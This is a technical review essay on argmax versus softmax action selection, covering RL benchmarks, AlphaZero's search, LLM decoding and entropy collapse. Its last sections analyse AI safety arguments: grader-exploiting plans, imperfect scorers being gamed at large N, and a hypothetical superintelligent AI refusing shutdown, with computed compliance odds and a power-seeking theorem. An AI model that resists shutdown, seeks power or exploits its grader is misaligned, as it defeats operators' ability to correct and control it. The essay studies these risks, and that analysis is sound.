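In the other three tasks, the same distortion helped. In Obstacle2D, a wall stands between the start and the goal. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 200 if it hits the wall, and gets 500 at the goal. The PPO agent moved up to the wall and stopped. The randomness in its actions then shrank, so it became even less likely to try going around. The soft critic gave higher scores near the two ends of the wall, and the soft actor-critic agent got past. On Hopper, entropy led the robot to lean further forward than the plain critic's scores favored at that stage of training. This was risky but led to faster hopping later.

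Adjusting the temperature automatically helped soft actor-critic on some of the precise tasks, but it still didn't overtake PPO on any of them. The same temperature applies to all states, even though the agent needs to act precisely in some and more randomly in others.

Their own fix, SAC-AdaEnt, switches the entropy term off state by state. At each state it samples several actions and scores them with both critics. If the two lists of scores are similar, the actor learns from the soft critic as usual. If they differ too much, it learns from the plain one. The results, with standard deviations, were:

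| Version | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the quadrotor is clear. On the vehicle, the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement, and five runs aren't enough to be sure of it. Results on Hopper changed little on average but became less predictable. The same switch also helped soft Q-learning on both precise tasks, so the problem isn't limited to soft actor-critic.

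Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a check on their explanation, not as an algorithm for general use, because comparing two critics properly at every state is unrealistic with many action dimensions. Their measure of similarity is also based on the angle between the critics' lists of scores, which disagreements barely change when all the scores are large. If one critic rates two actions 101 and 102 and the other rates them 102 and 101, their similarity is 0.99995 out of 1, although they disagree about which action is better.

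Together with the results of Yu and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that the entropy term in the critic is risky. It helps when the agent would otherwise settle too early on mediocre behavior, but it greatly hurts performance when success depends on a few exact actions.

### Soft actor-critic against TD3

TD3 is a fairer comparison for soft actor-critic than PPO is, because the two share most of their design and differ mainly in the training objective and the value update. Ball and Roberts found that they performed similarly when the settings were matched. Besides the four tasks described earlier, they tested both algorithms on the simulated humanoid, where the difference was again not significant (p = 0.29).

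Even the differences that did appear are not very secure. Soft actor-critic's win on HalfCheetah has a p-value of 0.009, and TD3's win on Hopper has one of 0.029. With five tasks, any single result should have a p-value below 0.01 to be credible, and only the HalfCheetah result does. Adding a third hidden layer to the networks, which has nothing to do with entropy, also significantly improved results on HalfCheetah. TD3 also needs less computation, because it updates its actor half as often.

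Neither argmax-style training nor soft training had a large advantage over the other on these robots, where such an advantage should have shown up if it existed.

### Racing and walking robots

Simulated benchmarks leave out much, including delays, worn motors and human opponents. Several systems have been tested under these conditions, and their designers used both kinds of training.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone trained with PPO that raced three human champions through a course of gates and won 15 of 25 races. Zhang and colleagues write that most recent work on robots uses PPO or similar methods, often together with imitation of human or expert examples, even though soft actor-critic scores well on benchmarks. They cite Swift as an example.

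Soft training has also produced an agent that beat top human drivers in a realistic racing game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe the agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained it with a version of soft actor-critic whose critic learns the distribution of future returns instead of just the average. A team of Sophy cars lost to four of the best human drivers in July 2021 and beat them 104 to 52 in October, after improvements to the training.

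Sophy shows that soft actor-critic can handle precise control, since racing takes at least as much precision as driving Zhang and colleagues' simulated car. This is consistent with their argument, because a low enough temperature and a well-designed reward avoid the problem they describe.

Humanoid robots offer a closer comparison, because the same group has trained them both ways. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) ran TD3 on many simulated robots in parallel, with very large batches, and transferred the result to a real humanoid. They also tried a soft version, FastSAC, but found it less stable, and suspected that maximising entropy over so many joints was the cause. That would fit the arithmetic above, in which the penalty for precision grows with the number of joints.

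Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, the group got both algorithms to work. With carefully chosen settings, FastSAC and FastTD3 each learned to walk in about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, despite rough ground and random pushes. The group also ran the controllers on two models of humanoid robot.

None of this tests softmax in deployment. FastTD3's actor outputs one action for each state, and operators normally run actors trained with PPO or soft actor-critic on their mean action. Random variation in its actions doesn't help a drone fly through a gate at high speed. However engineers train these controllers, the deployed network normally gives the same action whenever the state is the same, so the difference between the two camps in the LessWrong thread more or less disappears.

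### Tree search in board games

The robots above react to each state without planning. Programs that play board games do plan, so they bear more directly on what Dai and Turner disagreed about. The best-known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). Its network takes a position and gives a probability π₀(a) for each legal move a, along with an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations:

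1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

   where Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for the position, and c is a constant.

2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds the position and asks the network who will win.
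3. It updates the averages and counts along the path, and starts again from the top.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations for each move. It then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search had visited that move. Its network was trained to predict those visit counts and the final result of the game. In matches, AlphaZero always played the most-visited move.

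AlphaZero mixes hard and soft choices. It uses argmax for each step down the search tree and for its moves in real games, but it samples its moves in training. Its value estimates contain no entropy bonus. The search covers only a tiny part of the tree, favoring moves that the network already rates as likely to be good, much as Turner said people do.

Choosing the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest average protects against the optimizer's curse. A move tried only twice may have a high average by luck. If the search keeps returning to that move, either its average falls or it stays high over many more visits.

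The visit counts have a further property, which Grill, Altché and colleagues worked out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020). Each visit to a move reduces its bonus, so the search moves on to another, and after many visits the totals in step 1 are about the same for every move. Call this common total K. Setting the expression equal to K and solving for the share of visits gives approximately

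$$p(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_0(a)}{K - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where |A| is the number of moves. This is also exactly the distribution that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, p)$$

Although every step of the search is an argmax, its visit counts approximate the solution to a regularised problem that favours good moves but penalises moving away from what the network suggested. The KL divergence in this penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one that produces softmax, and the formula for the solution has a fraction where softmax has an exponential.

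Suppose three moves have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the network finds them equally plausible, and c = 1.25. The visits then divide like this:

| Total visits | λ | Best move (0.6) | Second (0.5) | Third (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.167 | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 85% | 13% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

λ plays the part of a temperature, and it falls as the search gets longer. A program with little time to think stays close to its first impressions, and one with plenty of time approaches argmax. This resembles Ortega and Braun's antelope, except that here the temperature really does follow from the amount of computation.

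The search tries the third move far more often than a softmax would. After 800 visits, about 3% of the search's visits have gone to that move. A softmax with the same odds between the first two moves would pick the third about 0.006% of the time. The extra visits are useful because the third move's estimated value of 0.1 may be wrong.

Grill and colleagues then calculated the solution exactly and used it in place of the visit counts. Their version did better than the original, especially when the search was short. With few visits, the counts are only a crude approximation of it, and a good move that the search never tried gets a count of zero.

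The search in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) adds Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the network's move probabilities and keeps the moves with the highest totals. It divides its effort among these moves, repeatedly drops the weaker half, and plays the survivor with the highest sum of noise, log-probability and scaled value. If every move's value were known, this would be an exact draw from the KL-penalised softmax, because adding Gumbel noise to scores and taking the highest is equivalent to sampling from their softmax. The network also learns from a softmax of this form instead of from visit counts. The method matched earlier programs with long searches and did much better with very short ones.

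These results partly support both sides of the LessWrong exchange. An agent learns better from a softened target than from the single top move, particularly when the search is short and its values are noisy. But AlphaZero's designers had it take the top move when the result counted, and λ falls as the search gets longer, so more computation moves even the soft target closer to the single top move.

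In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a deterministic strategy can be optimal. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player whose bets follow predictably from their hand reveals the hand. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker and samples its actions from a probability distribution in real games. It gets these probabilities by playing against copies of itself and shifting toward actions that would have earned more, without an entropy bonus or temperature.

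## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a command such as a web search or a few lines of code. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. Like Pluribus, and unlike most trained robots, these agents often choose at random when doing real work.

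The random choice happens at every token. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program can then draw a token from those probabilities (*sampling*) or always take the likeliest one (*greedy decoding*). Dividing the logits by a temperature α gives everything in between. For three tokens, the probabilities might be:

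| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| α = 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A language model is first trained to predict human text. After this stage, its logits measure how likely each token is to come next rather than how much reward it would bring, so they aren't Q-values. Greedy decoding at that stage picks the most likely token, which may not be the most useful one. Later training with rewards makes the most likely token and the most useful one coincide more often.

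Sampling should be risky in long texts, because one bad token can ruin the work. If each token has a 1% chance of being a ruinous mistake, a text of 1,000 tokens will avoid one about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it will avoid one 99% of the time. So an agent can sample long texts reliably only if its model puts almost no probability on ruinous tokens, or if it can notice and repair its mistakes. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, so a softmax over scores that barely separate good tokens from bad would almost always pick a wrong one. Learning from human text solves most of this problem before the model receives any reward, much as a good reference policy does for a robot with a million useless actions.

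### The most probable text can be a bad one

Greedy decoding takes the argmax at each token, but the resulting text may not be the most likely one overall. Suppose a text can start with A (60%) or B (40%). A has three equally likely continuations, so each full text starting with A has a probability of 20%. B has one continuation with a probability of 90%, so that full text has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it can't produce this more likely text.

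Finding the most probable text usually takes far too much computation, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to do it for machine translation. Adding a token always makes a text less probable, so their search can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one so far. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German, and compared it with greedy decoding and with *beam search*, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

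| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. This can happen because each added token lowers a translation's total probability. Suppose the model gives a 0.01% chance to stopping immediately and a 70% chance to each token of a good translation. A good translation of 10 tokens then has a probability of 2.8%, but one of 30 tokens has a probability of only 0.002%, which is less than that of the empty translation. Consistent with this, the problem grew with length, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

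A larger, better model still ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring a minimum length mostly produced translations just above the minimum. But on the roughly half of the test set where it was feasible to require the same length as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0. So maximizing did slightly better than beam search once the length requirement removed the effect of the model's worst scoring error.

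This is the best evidence for the guess in the LessWrong thread that a search for the best-scoring 600-token essay would end in one endlessly repeated word. An essay of fixed length can't be empty, so repetition would be the corresponding failure. The evidence also fits Turner's view that a narrow search among plausible candidates avoids problems that a complete search would encounter. But it doesn't support softmax, because greedy decoding worked well and the experiments didn't include sampling. The experiments also date from 2019 and used models that could only translate. A model trained with rewards may make different errors.

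### Developers have stopped recommending low temperatures

The usual advice was once to keep the temperature low. A Gemini prompting guide from February 2025, quoted in the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash thinking temperature*, gives 0.2 as a general starting point, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 30. The user who started the thread reported that a Gemini reasoning model did better at a temperature of 1, in both coding and everyday use. That is one person's impression, but the official advice later moved toward higher temperatures too.

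Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

Google has since deprecated the temperature setting, along with top-p and top-k. The change log Tech Dev Notes (2026) dates the change to 21 July 2026. In its migration guide, Google states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings and that future models will return an error. It advises users who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into their instructions instead.

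Anthropic has similarly restricted its models' sampling settings in steps. Users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could set temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's 2025 migration guide. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed in Claude Opus 4.7. According to LiteLLM, software with a similar purpose, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request with a non-default temperature or top-p.

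Greedy decoding might cause loops because a phrase that has already appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. If the model assigns a 10% chance to leaving the loop at the end of each round, a greedy agent never leaves, while a sampling agent leaves after ten rounds on average. The robot that always turns left at the wrong junction has the same problem, but a language model can use all of its earlier text, so a better model would detect the repetition.

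Google says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature. This is a weaker claim than that softmax is better in general. When a model is trained at one temperature, any other temperature produces text unlike what it was trained on, and a model trained for greedy decoding might do worse with sampling. Companies may also remove the temperature setting for other reasons, such as having fewer configurations to test. Users who can't choose the temperature also don't learn which sampling rule the company applies.

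Google offers a *thinking level* setting in place of temperature. It limits how much reasoning the model does before it answers, so a user who wants a better answer now raises the thinking level instead of lowering the temperature.

Agents built on such models can do long tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR compared models rather than decoding rules, so its results don't show whether greedy decoding would have done better or worse. But an agent evidently doesn't need to score every possible plan to be highly capable, which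 is roughly what Turner argued.

### Whether training turns softmax into argmax

Developers usually refine a language model with reinforcement learning. The older recipe uses the KL-penalized objective, with the model from before this stage as the reference policy. Newer recipes for mathematics and programming often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if not. In the popular algorithm *GRPO*, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

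Some of these recipes drop the KL penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Ericsson (2025), in a blog post of the same title, reports that the team trained eleven open models from four families without the penalty, using three algorithms. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training run, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. Entropy then kept falling towards zero. Researchers call this decline *entropy collapse*.

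Without a penalty or an entropy bonus, the objective is expected reward alone, and writing the same correct answer every time is one way to maximize it. So is spreading probability over all the correct answers. To see why training favors the first, take the token probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% again and suppose only one token leads to a correct answer. Each token's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward. If one update adds the advantages to the logits, the result is:

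| Correct token | Probabilities after the update | Entropy (0.90 before) |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.61 |
| The least likely | 51%, 26%, 23% | 1.03 |

Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely turn out better than average, and it rises when unlikely tokens do. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, which is proportional to its advantage. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. The tokens their models already rated likely were usually better than average, so training kept making them more likely.

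They also fitted a curve to the relation between a model's test score R and its entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the data. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the score is 16% at H = 1, 37% at H = 0.5, 48% at H = 0.1 and 50% at H = 0. Lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by 21 points, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0 raises the score by only 2. The score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. Ericsson reports that a fit to the first 36 updates predicted the scores for the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

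The close fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes the higher scores, because both change steadily as training proceeds, and any two such quantities can lie close to a smooth curve. The ceiling applies only to runs in which nobody intervenes to keep entropy up.

The algorithm itself can cause some of the collapse. GRPO typically uses PPO's 20% limit on changes in probability, so a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy even when the rewards are random, while the limit on decreases raises it. Part of the drift towards argmax may therefore be unrelated to what the model has learned about the task.

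Cui and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus or KL penalty didn't solve the problem. A small share of tokens accounts for much of the covariance, so they treated only those differently. *Clip-Cov* leaves some of them out of the update, and *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to them alone. The documentation of verl, a software library for this kind of training, gives the results for two sizes of the same model, averaged over seven mathematics tests in verl's *Recipe* (2025):

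| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a looser limit on increases | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times as high. The largest gains were about 15 points, for the bigger model on each of two sets of hard competition problems. Each set has 30 problems, so the model solved four or five more per set. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on one of the other tests at both model sizes.

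Later results cast doubt on whether more entropy is generally better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by performance. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on. Its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, with greedy decoding, while the best method at the larger size reached 77.2%.

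Clip-Cov had the best average at the smaller size, but the larger model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 updates and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required form. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training runs, also reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. The account describes low entropy in other runs as "productive sharpening".

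Researchers have tried opposite approaches to entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage longer and deeper reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards the model only for low entropy, without telling it which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes the same conflict among earlier findings and examines whether entropy has a direct causal effect on performance.

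A simple example shows how both kinds of result could be true. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 70 of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If the model samples one answer to each question, it gets 48 right on average. If training sharpens it until it always gives its most likely answer, it gets 70 right without having learned anything new. But it will get the other 30 wrong on every try, whereas the original model would almost certainly get each of them right at least once in 64 tries.

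Sharpening also harms *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated. In the example, the sharpened model is fully confident on all 100 questions and wrong on 30, so an agent could not use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

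Training for checkable rewards tends to push softmax policies towards argmax, at least in research runs where nobody prevents it. But the trained models may still be far from argmax over whole texts. If entropy averages 0.02 per token, the model is close to certain at most steps. Over 10,000 tokens, though, the entropy adds up to 200, so a typical text has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷ and the model will practically never write the same long text twice.

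The remaining randomness is also uneven. *Reasoning with Exploration* found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". This pattern resembles the maze example, where the agent should toss a coin at the first fork and then walk on decisively. But high entropy at a word doesn't prove that randomness helps there.

Commercial models may be further from argmax than these research models. Google's warning about low temperatures suggests that Gemini 3 still had substantial entropy at some tokens, because changing the temperature has almost no effect on a model that already puts nearly all its probability on one token.

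### Voting among samples

An agent can also sample several complete solutions and then choose one answer. In *majority voting*, it takes the final answer that occurs most often, which is an argmax over answers instead of solutions. Suppose the single most probable solution has a probability of 10% and ends in the answer 12, while thirty other solutions have a probability of 2% each and all end in 15. The most probable answer is then 15, with 60%, even though the most probable solution ends in 12. Greedy decoding produces only one solution, so it can't add up the probabilities of different solutions that share an answer.

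In the 100-question example, majority voting with enough samples gets 70 right, the same as sharpening. Voting requires extra computation on every question instead of during training, but the model can still produce the other answers. On the remaining 30 questions, the most common answer is wrong, so more votes only make it more certain to win. Voting also needs answers that the agent can compare. This is easy with numbers but harder with programs, because two working programs hardly ever have the same text.

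### Best-of-N and imperfect scorers

For programs and essays, an agent can use best-of-N and leave the choice to a scorer. As N grows, this approaches an argmax over everything the model could write. At moderate N it stays fairly close to the model, because a text with probability p can't have a probability above N × p after the selection. If the scores never tie, the KL divergence from the original policy is

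$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

That is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. N therefore works much like an inverse temperature, even though the final choice is an argmax.

Whether a larger N helps depends on the scorer. Suppose the true quality of a model's texts varies along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer rates nearly all of them correctly. But one text in a thousand is a bad text, with a true quality of −3, that fools the scorer into giving it 5. The average true quality of the text that best-of-N picks is then:

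| N | With a perfect scorer | With the flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −3.00 |

Drawing more samples always helps with the perfect scorer, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. With the flawed scorer, quality peaks at a little under 100 samples and then falls, because larger samples almost certainly include a text that the scorer wrongly rates highly. The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain this fall, since equal noise in all the scores wouldn't lower quality.

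Softmax doesn't fix this problem, because the exponential in the KL-penalized optimum gives enormous weight to the few texts with a score of 5. At α = 1, bad texts make up 8% of the choices and the average quality is 0.67. At α = 0.5, they make up 75% and the average is −1.74. The average never exceeds about 0.7 at any temperature, while best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N samples, reaches 1.98 with N = 100. Best-of-N does better because it uses only the ranking, so a hugely inflated score counts no more than one just above the rest.

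Another kind of soft selection works better. If the penalty grows with the square of how far each text's probability rises above the model's, the best policy weights texts in proportion to how far their scores exceed a threshold and never picks texts below it. With a threshold of 1.3, the average quality in the example is 1.74. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves higher quality, but with this method more samples do no harm, because they only bring the agent closer to a fixed policy.

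Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They prove that best-of-N with an ideal N can do as well as any method if the model gives enough probability to good answers everywhere. But if the scorer is imperfect, a large N leads best-of-N to pick answers that the scorer overrates. Their algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, draws many candidates and accepts or rejects them at random using a threshold rule. They prove that its performance doesn't get worse as N increases. An operator still has to choose how strongly to penalize departures from the model, and the right strength depends on how unreliable the scorer is.

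### When an exact checker is available

The first column of the table applies if a program can check answers exactly. Researchers measure the benefit of sampling by *pass@N*, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is right. An agent with a perfect checker would reach this score because it could pick out the right answer. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best greedy accuracy on MATH500, 77.2%, had a pass@64 of 92.6%. Models trained with two other methods had lower greedy accuracy but higher pass@64 scores, 94.8% and 94.0%. So the model with the best greedy accuracy isn't necessarily the best when an agent can choose among 64 random answers.

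These figures overstate what an agent can do by itself in mathematics, because the researchers' checker had the correct answers. Software is a more realistic case because an agent can often run tests on its own code. But tests don't catch every error, and a large enough search will eventually find a program that passes them without working.

With a reliable checker, hard selection can make up for a very unreliable agent. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts include a success 63% of the time, and 500 attempts do so 99% of the time. A competitor that picked among the 500 at random would still succeed only 1% of the time, so Dai's claim clearly holds here for the final choice. But the attempts have to differ, because the checker can't help a greedy agent that writes the same failed program 500 times.

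## What softmax changes when the goal is wrong

With a reliable checker, an agent gains from every extra candidate it considers, but in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker argue that a thorough search with a flawed checker leads to disaster. Their example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Its *actor* proposes plans, its *grader* predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest grade.

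### The argument, premise by premise

1. Any grader that people can build gives some plans a grade that is far too high.
2. When plans are long and the world is open-ended, the AI has so many plans available that some of them fool the grader. If the grader is a group of enhanced humans who study each plan for 5,000 years, some sequence of actions would impair them and make them return a huge number. If it is a formula that counts diamonds in 100 years' time, some plan exploits an error in the prediction.
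3. The best of these plans get higher grades than any honest plan.
4. Argmax over all plans takes the highest grade, so it takes a plan that fools the grader.

The first two premises are plausible for any ambitious task. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor.

The third premise is easier to dispute, because a designer can cap the grades. If no grade can exceed 1 and some honest plans reach 1, argmax no longer has to pick a bad plan. Turner and Baker accept this, but they expect many bad plans to reach 1 as well, in which case the outcome depends on how the AI breaks ties.

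The fourth premise applies only to an AI that searches everything and whose goal is the grade itself. Turner and Baker compare a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work with one who wants to work hard. The first child eventually discovers that strange scribbles on a blackboard make his model of his mother return "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9, while the second has no reason to look for such scribbles.

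### Objections in the thread

One commenter read the advice as saying that nobody should build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans. He thought this might work if planning turned out not to be very useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it, but that otherwise researchers would have to learn how to get the benefits of planning safely. Turner replied that nobody needs to avoid planning altogether, but he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, so the objection still applies to any developer who needs a lot of search. Another commenter doubted that anything other than argmax-style reasoning would lead to superhuman intelligence.

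A third argument is that a sensible agent can evaluate methods of planning as well as plans. It would predict that searching every plan will turn up one that fools its own grader, so it would reject that method. This works for an agent that wants diamonds, but an agent that wants high grades would have no reason to reject the method.

Dai compared the problem to charity funding. Funders receive many proposals, some written to exploit their weaknesses, and respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, which nobody thinks is hopeless. Turner answered that funders can't avoid such applicants, whereas a designer doesn't have to build one into the AI.

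Dai also argued that an AI as capable as human society may need to search about as much as society does. Suppose one plan in a million fools the agent. An agent that considers three plans has about a three-in-a-million chance of encountering such a plan, but one that considers a million plans has a 63% chance. Limiting the agent to a few plans is therefore safe only if its work doesn't require a larger search.

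### Replacing argmax with softmax

The commenter, apparently Cannell, thought softmax removes the problem. In his view, alignment researchers worry that argmax is both necessary for competition and inherently unsafe, but they are wrong that it is necessary. Dai replied that if competition requires softmax instead, the same argument should apply to softmax.

The formula supports Dai. Suppose that all but one of the 10²⁰ plans in the earlier example (20 steps with 10 actions each) are honest and have the same grade. At α = 1, the one plan that fools the grader gets half the probability if its grade is higher by ln(10²⁰), or about 46. If it gets a grade of 10 million and honest plans get 9, the gap is so much larger than 46 that softmax almost certainly chooses it.

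Dai's own example was shutdown. Suppose somebody builds an AI with a flawed goal, it becomes superintelligent, and its operators order it to shut down. By its own estimates, staying on is worth vastly more than shutting down, so softmax picks staying on with a probability close to 1. With two options and a gap of 20 between their scores, the chance of compliance at α = 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{20}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

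or about 2 in a billion.

A higher temperature weakens this result, but it also makes the agent worse at everything else. The last column below shows how often the delivery robot would choose its best route at the same temperature:

| α | Chance of accepting shutdown | Chance of taking the main road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000002% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 10 | 12% | 37% |
| 20 | 27% | 35% |

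At α = 20, the robot chooses almost evenly among its three routes, and the AI still refuses to shut down nearly three times out of four.

The chance that the AI complies with shutdown also depends on how many plans lead to each outcome. More plans probably avoid shutdown than end in it, since an agent that stays on has many possible futures and one that is switched off has only one. For softmax over plans to be as likely to comply as to resist, the AI would need about 485 million separate plans that end in shutdown for each plan that avoids it.

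The maximum-entropy objective makes this worse, because it gives the agent a bonus for having choices. Suppose all rewards are zero, the agent has three actions per step besides shutting down, and γ = 0.99. The entropy bonuses then make staying on worth about 110α more than shutting down. Softmax divides this gap by the temperature α, which cancels, so the agent almost never accepts shutdown at any temperature, even though it has no other goal.

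A reference policy can protect the operators better. Suppose the AI has a KL penalty, and its reference policy resists shutdown once in a billion times. With a gap of 20 and α = 1, the AI resists 33% of the time. If the reference policy resists once in a trillion times, the AI resists 0.05% of the time. But if the gap grows to 40, the AI resists almost always, even with that reference policy. Only a reference policy that never resists is safe for every gap, and nobody can verify by testing that a policy never resists.

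### Does the selection rule affect power-seeking?

Dai's reply concerns one goal with one large gap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study many goals in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, and their result doesn't assume that the agent maximizes anything.

Their example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the two fruits. The agent's choice depends on a parameter θ, such as a utility for each of the three outcomes. Swapping utilities between outcomes permutes θ.

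A decision rule is *retargetable* from A to B with multiplicity n if, whenever some θ makes A more likely than B, there are n permutations of θ that make B more likely than A. The permuted parameters must all be allowed and all different from one another. The theorem is that, for such a rule, the permuted versions of any θ that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1.

There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. An agent that picks the highest utility chooses survival in four cases and death in two, which is the predicted ratio of 2 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition also covers a rule that picks an outcome uniformly at random, and one that chooses death if a number from 1 to 6 is 1. It doesn't cover a rule that chooses death whatever the parameter.

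Softmax, or Boltzmann choice, meets the condition as well. If it makes death more likely than both fruits together, death must have the highest utility. Swapping that utility with the cherry's makes survival more likely, and so does swapping it with the apple's. The chance of survival is:

| Utility of death | Argmax | Softmax, α = 1 | Softmax, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (highest) | 0% | 0.7% | 58% |
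| 5 | 100% | 99.3% | 67% |
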